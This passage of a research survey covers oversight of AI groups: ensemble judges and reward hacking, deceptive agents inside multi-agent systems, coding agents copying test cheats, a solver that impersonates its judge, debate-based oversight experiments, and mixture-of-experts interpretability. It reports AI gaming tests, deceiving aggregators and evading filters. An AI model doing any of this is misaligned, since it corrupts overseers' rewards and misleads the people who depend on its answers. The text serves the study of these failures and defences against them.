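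Two theoretical papers from 2026 specify when averaging helps. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, considered a system that generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the judges' errors follow bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the judges have no constant bias, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

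$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of effective votes. With 64 answers and one judge, the limit is about $2.9\sigma$. Five independent judges lower it to $1.3\sigma$. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges lower it only to $2.2\sigma$, and an unlimited number would lower it only to $2.0\sigma$. A wider search raises the limit, though slowly.

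*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on an ensemble of reward models approaches the result of training on the ideal reward as the ensemble grows, provided the models' errors are unbiased. If the reward models share errors, reward hacking persists. The damage also depends on $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. The optimal trained model gives an answer with reward $r$ a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$.

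Suppose the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.25 and one of five reward models overrates a bad answer by 1. The average score is then 0.2 too high, which multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. If all five models overrate it by 1, the odds rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. With a stronger penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the same shared error would multiply the odds by only about 2.7.

An overseer who watches for disagreement among judges will miss an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab proved that the judges' scores alone cannot distinguish a good answer from one that all the judges overrate by the same amount. Telling them apart requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors. If a stronger model provides that measure, random errors in its ratings look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab propose using two reference measures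 whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that checks the answer and a separate model that rates it.

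## Experiments with a misaligned component inside a group

Shared mistakes limit what a group of honest components can achieve. A misaligned component can do further harm by giving wrong answers on purpose and persuading other components to repeat them. Researchers measure this harm by adding a misaligned component to a working group and comparing the results with and without it.

### One bad component among seven

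Suppose a town has seven models that forecast tomorrow's rainfall. Six are honest and forecast 18, 19, 20, 20, 21 and 22 millimetres, and the seventh is misaligned. If the town picks a model at random, it publishes the misaligned model's forecast one time in seven.

Picking by score can be much worse if the bad component can inflate its score. Suppose a system has seven programs written for the same job and picks at random among those that pass an automatic test. One cheats and always passes. If the other six each pass half the time, the system picks the cheating program 28% of the time. If the job is so hard that they each pass only 10% of the time, it picks the cheating program 75% of the time. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in coding agents. Models that assigned work to other agents could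 come to favour agents that cheated, and cheating programs survived a step that chose among several candidates.

Averaging gives one bad component even more control if its reports have no limits. The six honest forecasts add up to 120, so a bad model can move the average of all seven to 50 by reporting 230. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one bad component with nonzero weight can force any weighted average to any value. Limiting reports to a fixed range, such as probabilities between 0 and 1, reduces the damage.

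The median, or middle value, is much harder to move. In the rainfall example it is 20 whether the bad model reports 0 or 230. With seven reports, the median stays within the range of the honest forecasts as long as no more than three models are bad. Three bad models can still bias it by all reporting huge amounts, which makes the median equal to the highest honest forecast.

Some rules that look robust fail when bad components cooperate. One such rule picks the report with the smallest total squared distance from all the others. Suppose five honest models forecast 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, one bad model reports 700, and another reports 133, roughly the average of all seven. The rule picks 133. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which compares each report only with its nearest neighbours. In this example, Krum would pick 19, 20 or 21. It tolerates two bad components out of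 seven, one fewer than the median does, but it also works when each report is a long list of numbers, such as a proposed change to a neural network.

A group of language models can vote even when their answers are not numbers. If seven honest models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time. If one of the seven always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right 90% of the time, still more often than a single honest model. With two such saboteurs it is right 74% of the time, less often than a single honest model. The group would tolerate less sabotage if the honest models' errors were correlated.

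### Agreement without a trusted aggregator

These rules assume a trusted aggregator that receives one report from each component. Without an aggregator, the components have to exchange messages, and a bad one can send different messages to different recipients. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved that honest components can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of the group is bad. A group therefore needs at least $3m+1$ components to tolerate $m$ bad ones, or seven to tolerate two.

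The simplest case in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" has a commander and two lieutenants, and any one of the three may be a traitor. Lieutenant A hears "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant B tells A that the commander ordered a retreat. Either B is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and A cannot tell which. A has to attack in case the commander is loyal. For the same reason, B has to obey whatever order the commander gives. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

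The bound applies when messages arrive intact, recipients know who sent them, and members notice when a message is missing. If members can also add signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal members can agree however many traitors there are, because B can no longer misreport the commander's order.

Members of a group can agree on a wrong answer. The theory of Byzantine fault tolerance was also designed for components that are more predictable than language models. It assumes that honest members follow the algorithm exactly, and Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting makes a computer reliable only if all its working processors produce the same output from the same input. Two honest language models often give different answers to the same question.

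*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested how well language models reach agreement. Each group consisted of 4, 8 or 16 copies of one of two small Qwen models. Each copy started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. With no bad agents, groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger model succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller one 15.8%. Merely telling the larger model that traitors might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

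The researchers then added between one and four bad agents to a group of eight honest ones. Success fell further, mostly because the group ran out of time, and it rarely settled on an invalid number. With up to three bad agents, the group was within the one-third bound. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also found that language models could fail to agree even when the number of bad agents was well within the bound, where a classical algorithm would have succeeded. A safer design would run the agreement procedure in ordinary code and use the models only to supply the values. A stalled group can still be dangerous, for example if it has to agree before raising an alarm.

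### A deceptive agent in a mixture of agents

A mixture of agents is a system in which language models read and build on one another's answers. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied one with seven agents. Three answer the question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a final aggregator reads only the second set and writes the output.

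In one test, the system answered 805 open questions, and a language model compared its answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The honest mixture won 49.2% of the comparisons after a correction for answer length. When a large model in the second layer became deceptive, the win rate fell to 37.9%. The aggregator alone scored 38.1%, so one deceptive agent erased the benefit of the mixture.

The loss was smaller in other versions of the test. In one setup, the mixture won 48.3% of comparisons when its second layer had no deceptive agents, 43.8% with one, 38.1% with two and 24.7% with three. A mixture with one weaker deceiver still beat the aggregator alone.

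In the second test, the system answered multiple-choice questions about a long passage. Each agent except the aggregator received a different part of the passage, and the aggregator had to rely on what the others wrote. One deceptive agent reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. The aggregator scored 37.9% without the passage or any help. The honest agents already knew the correct answers, so this was mainly a test of whom the aggregator would believe. The result doesn't show that the mixture would do worse than a single model that could read the whole passage.

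Removing the deceptive agent raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on the aggregator and the kind of deception, even though the system lost that agent's part of the passage.

The deceptive agents' position also mattered. Wolf and colleagues made three of the seven agents deceptive in a version where all but the aggregator could read the full passage. With the more harmful of two kinds of deceptive agent, accuracy was 64.2% when all three were in the second layer and 23.2% when all three were in the first. Deceptive agents in the second layer had read honest answers, which weakened their deception. Those that ignored the honest answers did more harm when they were closer to the aggregator.

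The 23.2% result is especially worrying because the aggregator never read the deceptive agents' answers. It read only the answers of three honest agents, which had the passage and the correct option but had also read the false arguments. Without deceptive agents, the same system scored 97.4%. A vote among honest agents would not prevent this kind of damage if they had already read and repeated the false arguments.

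Larger aggregators were less vulnerable on the reading task. With one deceptive agent in the second layer, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 71.8% with an 8-billion-parameter aggregator, from 97.4% to 87.8% with 70 billion parameters, and from 99.0% to 91.8% with 405 billion. But a deceptive agent did about the same harm on the open questions regardless of the aggregator's size.

Wolf and colleagues tested four defences that don't require knowing which agent is deceptive. The one that needs the least computation converts the second-layer answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, sorts them into two clusters, and discards the smaller cluster. It raised accuracy on the divided reading task from 44% to 82% and restored the full score on the open questions. Running the aggregator on every subset of the answers and then clustering the results did about as well, reaching 80% on the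 reading task. Taking a majority vote over those subsets reached 61%, and showing the aggregator the clusters without discarding any answers reached 55%.

Discarding the minority works only if the honest agents are the majority. It would also silence a single honest agent warning about the rest, which is when a mixture was supposed to be most useful. A deceptive agent that knew about the filter might word its answers to resemble the honest ones. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes that each agent instead judge how much to trust the messages it receives and filter them before revising its answer.

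### When agents learn whom to consult

Another possible defence is to train the agents to choose how they communicate. In *Agent Q-Mix*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that decide each round whether to work alone, share their work with everyone, consult one other agent, collect everybody's answers, pass work on for checking, or debate with a partner. Training rewards the group for correct answers and penalises it for long exchanges.

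The researchers replaced one of the three agents with an adversary that deliberately gave wrong answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. Agent Q-Mix's accuracy fell by 2.86 percentage points, compared with 8.57 for a standard debate and 10 for each of two other multi-agent systems. This difference is encouraging, but the test had only 70 questions, so the losses correspond to two, six and seven questions.

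Jiang and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to communicate in ways that limit an unreliable member's influence. The accuracy figures are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. Agent Q-Mix was also much more accurate than debate before the attack (92.9% versus 78.6%), and that higher starting accuracy may explain the result instead.

### Cheating that spreads

A bad component can also change what the honest ones do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design of each experiment in advance. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it, and an honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

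When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence in the team instructions rather than to team membership. The sentence told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

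In the following rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat copied the method. A rejected cheat may still be harmful because it shows other agents how to pass the test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheat and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted or rejected. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

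These figures show why counting only the misaligned agents' own votes can greatly understate the danger. If one of seven agents cheats and the other six stay honest, cheating loses the vote six to one. But if each of the six independently has a 44% chance of copying the cheat before the vote, cheating wins a majority about 54% of the time. Collecting votes before the agents see one another's work would prevent this, but the agents would also lose the benefits of working together.

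Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning in the team chat and to 2 with two warnings. In another experiment, the cheating rate after a warning was 20% when the cheat had no label and 82% when the system had accepted it. A note in the record of submitted work had almost no effect. An honest member can therefore protect a group, but it needs to speak early and where the others pay attention.

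Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues, who used different tasks and methods of cheating, found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats in up to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. Some weak models also rarely copied cheats, perhaps because they could not work out how. Including resistant models in a group might slow the spread, but Vaid's live teams and networks consisted of copies of a single model.

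### Misaligned teams without a planted traitor

A group can behave badly even if its designers don't plant a bad member in it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten were consulting tasks, such as advising on how to raise a bank's profits, and two were software tasks. One software task was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating fewer patients saved money but missed more cases.

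Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly by how well the work followed the published principles used to train Claude. On the consulting tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers excluded all refusals. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

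The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and agents that worked only on a financial projection or a web search did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Agents that did raise concerns had little effect. Other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software project, an agent had a more balanced design of its own but approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

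The result doesn't hold for every model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared on the consulting and hospital tasks but remained just as large on a task about recommending news. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. Every team consisted of copies of one model in different roles, so the study is evidence about dividing work and responsibility, not about combining models with different values.

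How a team earns its rewards may also matter. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project, Park (2026) trained small models to write code for a weaker model to grade. When three agents shared one reward, the grade exceeded the true success rate by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The excess was 0.16 for a single agent, but the difference between 0.25 and 0.16 is within the margin of error. When each agent was rewarded only for the change it made to the team's grade, the excess fell to 0.03.

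### Comparing the group with a single model

The table compares groups containing one bad agent with a single honest model, because a loss of accuracy inside a group does not show that a single model would be safer. It covers only the tests with results for both. Scores for the open questions are shares of comparisons won, and the other scores are shares of correct answers.

| Test and system | Single honest model | Honest group | Group with one bad agent |
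|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, mixture of agents | 38.1% | 49.2% | 37.9% |
| Multiple choice, debate | 74.3% | 78.6% | 70.0% |
| Multiple choice, Agent Q-Mix | 74.3% | 92.9% | 90.0% |

Vaid, Shen and colleagues, and Park also compared groups with lone agents. Berdoz and colleagues had no single-model comparison, because they tested agreement, which requires more than one agent. Their experiments can show that a group is fragile, but not that a single model would be safer. The reading test by Wolf and colleagues has the same limitation, because its lone model could not read the passage.

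The comparisons in the table are incomplete because they assume that the single model is honest. Suppose each model independently has a 10% chance of being a saboteur that gets every question wrong. A single model would then have an expected accuracy of about 67% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with about 74% for a debate among three models, even if the debate got everything wrong whenever two or more were saboteurs. The debate does better on average, although 27% of such groups would contain at least one saboteur and a debate with one saboteur does worse than a single honest model. An operator who cannot tell which models are honest therefore has a reason to prefer the debate, unless one saboteur is enough to cause a disaster.

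## Experiments with judges: debate, a single adviser and a vote

Researchers have tested whether people, or weaker models standing in for them, judge more accurately after hearing two rival AI advisers than after hearing one. The result depends heavily on how the single adviser chooses its side.

### One adviser or two

The experiments compare four arrangements. In the first, the judge answers alone. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer assigned at random, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and respond to each other.

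Suppose an adviser's own answers to two-option questions are right 75% of the time. A judge who always agrees with the adviser scores 50% in consultancy and 75% in open consultancy. If judges score 70% after a debate, debate looks far better than consultancy but worse than open consultancy.

Consultancy measures how far a persuasive adviser can mislead a judge, which is useful to know if the adviser may be misaligned. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares it to everyday use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Open consultancy is usually closer to this, because an ordinary chatbot gives the answer it prefers and on many questions is wrong much less than half the time.

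The benefit of debate also depends on what the judge can see. In several early experiments, the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see, and debate helped partly because they quoted from it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when model judges had the same material as the debaters, debate did not reliably beat letting the judges answer alone.

### Claims about COVID-19

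In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge marked a claim true or false, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then judged the claim again. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played both the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

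Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy with a single adviser. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to about 56% with consultancy. Sceptical judges improved with both, and debate's 4.7-point advantage among them could be due to chance.

The small overall change after consultancy conceals two large opposite effects. From the counts that Rahman and colleagues published, judges were right in about 84% of the sessions in which the consultant defended the truth, and in about 37% of those in which it defended a falsehood. These figures give a rough estimate for open consultancy. If the adviser is right with probability $q$, judges would be right with probability

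$$0.84q+0.37(1-q)$$

This equals debate's 70.1% when $q$ is about 0.70. A more accurate adviser would have served these judges better than debate, provided they responded to it the same way. In practice they would probably trust such an adviser more, which would make its occasional errors harder to catch.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

A judge who knows that a model is usually right is exposed to both confirmation bias and automation bias. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct.

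*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people and an older OpenAI model. Each person answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four, and participants knew that it was usually right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Everyone could then question the model before giving a final answer.

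Participants were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had accepted all of the model's answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about three, compared with about five in the other group. They also did better on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. This was a weaker test than a full debate, because the two arguments did not respond to each other.

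In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

The researchers also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people assisted by a model did better than both unassisted people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that many of them answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows, the situation oversight research is meant to prepare for.

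### The same debates judged by people and by models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in all. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, and neither could hide a source from the judge. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

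Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Carro and colleagues then showed up to 200 debates to each of several models.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant |
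|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate did not do worse than a single adviser for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The contrast between people and models in the paper's title is partly due to their different starting accuracy. Most of the models were already accurate before the debate, so it had few errors to correct and more chances to introduce new ones. When the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or false belief about each topic, their starting accuracy fell to around 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but hardly changed that of the other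 three commercial models. A model instructed to hold a false belief may also respond to evidence differently from a person who really holds one.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Companies often use one model to score another's answers during training, so a better judge could provide a better reward. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

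The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised the score by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. For one pair of Qwen models, the gain was 14.0 points, or 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions. The critic did not help in two pairs of smaller open models.

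Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In one of the pairs that did not benefit, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it began to summarise the arguments instead of testing them. The study cannot show how much each condition matters, because it covers only five pairs and both conditions fail in the same two.

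A single critique produced nearly all the benefit. In the three pairs that improved, removing the later rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not match the effect of adding a critic, so extra computation alone does not explain the benefit there.

### Training against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can prevent reward hacking during training, which better verdicts on a fixed set of answers may not do. A Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker Gemini model, which did not change, judged its solutions. In the debate version, the model in training also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

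Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing so in almost every answer by 60% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

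Debate created its own form of reward hacking. In early trials the critic won almost every time by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 50–150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will hack the judge unless something restrains them, but acknowledge that a word limit can prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

They also instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction because correct solutions were an easier way to win. When they told both the solver and the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic invented errors throughout training, yet the solver's accuracy still improved. An instruction in a prompt is a mild form of misalignment, and these results may not hold for a component that acquired a harmful goal in training and hides it.

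The judge in this experiment was also close to the solver in ability. The two models belonged to the same family, and the judge was slightly better at the problems when training began. Every problem had a definite answer. A person supervising a much more capable system on open-ended research would have none of these advantages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

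### Advisers that may change their minds

Standard debate requires one adviser to keep defending a false answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that lets advisers concede. Two models start with different answers and look for the claim their disagreement depends on. After each round, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker judge then reads the exchange. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

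The method works by moving influence from the judge to the advisers. Once they agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so its own ability matters little. This helps when the advisers are honest and know more than the judge. But if a dishonest adviser persuades the other, or both make the same mistake, the judge no longer hears any disagreement. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest, so their result doesn't show how the method would perform with a misaligned adviser.

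### Discussion followed by a vote

"Debate" also describes a method with no judge, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with voting immediately, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks and trying nine discussion formats.

| Model | One copy | Best discussion format, then a vote | Immediate vote |
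|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Discussion did slightly better on some of the individual benchmarks, but on average the immediate vote won.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a theorem. They represent each model's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A model with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 0.6. When it reads other models' answers, it adds one count for each. If its counts add up to $S$, its belief in the right answer is $p$, and it reads $n$ answers from models whose average belief is also $p$, then its expected new belief is

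$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}]=\frac{Sp+np}{S+n}=p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The belief may rise or fall in any particular discussion. If five models start with counts of three and two, the belief starts at 0.6. It rises to 0.8 if all five give the right answer and falls to 0.3 if none does. Its average over all possible outcomes is still 0.6.

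By Condorcet's theorem, if five independent models are each right with probability 0.6, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. In this example, a second vote after one round of discussion would be right only about 67% of the time. Each model's expected belief in the right answer is still 0.6, but all five have read the same answers and tend to be wrong together.

The theorem assumes that models count answers without evaluating the reasons for them, and that the average belief of the models being read matches the reading model's own. Discussion can therefore help if models can recognise a good argument, or if better-informed models have more influence.

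### When discussion improves on a vote

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, proved that the expected belief in the right answer rises if models attach a confidence to each answer, weight one another's answers by that confidence, and are on average more confident when they are right. In the example with five models, if each right answer adds two counts and each wrong answer adds one, the expected belief rises from 0.60 to about 0.68 in one round. If wrong answers add two counts and right answers add one, it falls to about 0.51. A misaligned model could exploit this rule by always reporting full confidence.

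Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to report their confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others. To start each discussion with more varied answers, they also generated ten and chose the five that differed most from one another. For one of the models, this raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five from 79% to 91%. Choosing varied answers improves the start of the discussion but doesn't change how beliefs move afterwards. The two methods together beat a vote among untrained copies in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.2 and 7.1 percentage points. Some of that gain could come from the extra training alone, but a control version trained without the reward for accurate confidence did worse in 15 of the 16.

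Another approach trains models to judge competing arguments. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model pairs of its own solutions, which often disagreed, and rewarded it for reaching the right answer after reading both. This improved later group discussions on mathematics problems. They also extended the theorem so that a model's own critique adds counts alongside those from its peers. The model's expected belief in the right answer then rises each round if its critique favours that answer more than its current belief does.

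The gains shrink quickly because each round adds to a model's total count, so new counts change its belief less. Suppose a model starts with five counts, and each round adds five from its peers and one from its own critique. If the critique always gives the right answer a probability 0.2 higher than the model's current belief does, that belief rises by about 0.018 in the first round and 0.003 in the tenth. The models' answers also become more alike, so the panel has fewer effective votes. Liu and colleagues argue that these two effects explain why discussions often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

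Carro and colleagues also tested discussion among judges who had already read a debate. It did not help the human judges, whose accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% for panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but rose from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels that mixed different models.

In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had a wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time. The judges in these mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the variety of models may not be the only cause.

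Since discussion helps only in some cases, a system could save it for those. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, built one in which a leading model answers first and consults others, one at a time, only when the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer suggest low confidence. They report accuracy comparable to that of a full group, with little more computation than one model uses. This design has a serious weakness for an overseer worried about misalignment, because the leader decides most questions alone. If it is confidently wrong or deliberately deceptive, the system never consults another model.

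## Inspections of trained mixture-of-experts models

Judges in a debate see only what the components write. An overseer with access to a model's internals can also examine the components themselves, and a mixture of experts seems well suited to this because it is already divided into parts. If each expert had one clear job, an overseer could list the jobs, watch which experts the model uses and remove any that cause trouble. Researchers disagree about how far real experts specialize this clearly.

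### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a unit that outputs one number for each token. Networks often represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. As a result, one neuron may respond to many unrelated concepts.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts to represent. It can represent them as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The first concept sets the neurons to (1, 0), the second to (−0.5, 0.87) and the third to (−0.5, −0.87), so all three change the first neuron. Later layers can detect a concept by measuring how far the activity points in its direction. The first concept alone gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three concepts, and the network can treat negative readings as zero. When the first two occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. This arrangement, called superposition, therefore works best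 for concepts that rarely appear together.

Researchers test for superposition with probes that predict from a small set of neurons whether a concept is present. If one neuron is enough for an accurate prediction, that neuron tracks the concept closely, but if the probe needs dozens, the network has spread the concept across them.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used probes to compare six mixture-of-experts models with six dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They tested 58 concepts, such as verbs, fractions in mathematical typesetting and words in capitals, with probes that read between 1 and 64 neurons. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds):

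$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Probes on experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron. Probes on dense models did much worse with one neuron, and adding more neurons closed only part of the gap. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, had cleaner neurons than a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion. Models that activate a smaller share of their experts also had cleaner neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts in each layer, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8.

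The method favours the experts in some ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which excluded many tokens that might have confused the probe. This filtering can also unbalance the test. If 90% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.95. They also reported the best result for each concept, chosen from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only 32 layers in the dense model.

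### Less superposition in a toy model

An earlier experiment suggests why experts might have cleaner neurons. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. A dense network used all 20 dimensions for every input, while the mixture-of-experts networks split them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts a network had, the fewer features it packed into each dimension. Features that the router sends to different experts cannot interfere with one another, so each feature is subject to interference from fewer others.

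The dense network still reconstructed the features more accurately at every setting, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Superposition is useful compression, and giving it up reduced accuracy. Chaudhari and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to language models, because their networks had no attention, did not predict text and learned from independent features.

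Designers can also add many small specialised parts to a finished model. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) replaced layers of dense language models with up to 86,000 small sublayers, only a few of which act on each token. These replacements copied the original layers more accurately than those produced by earlier methods, and their sublayers were about as specialised.

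### Labelling whole experts

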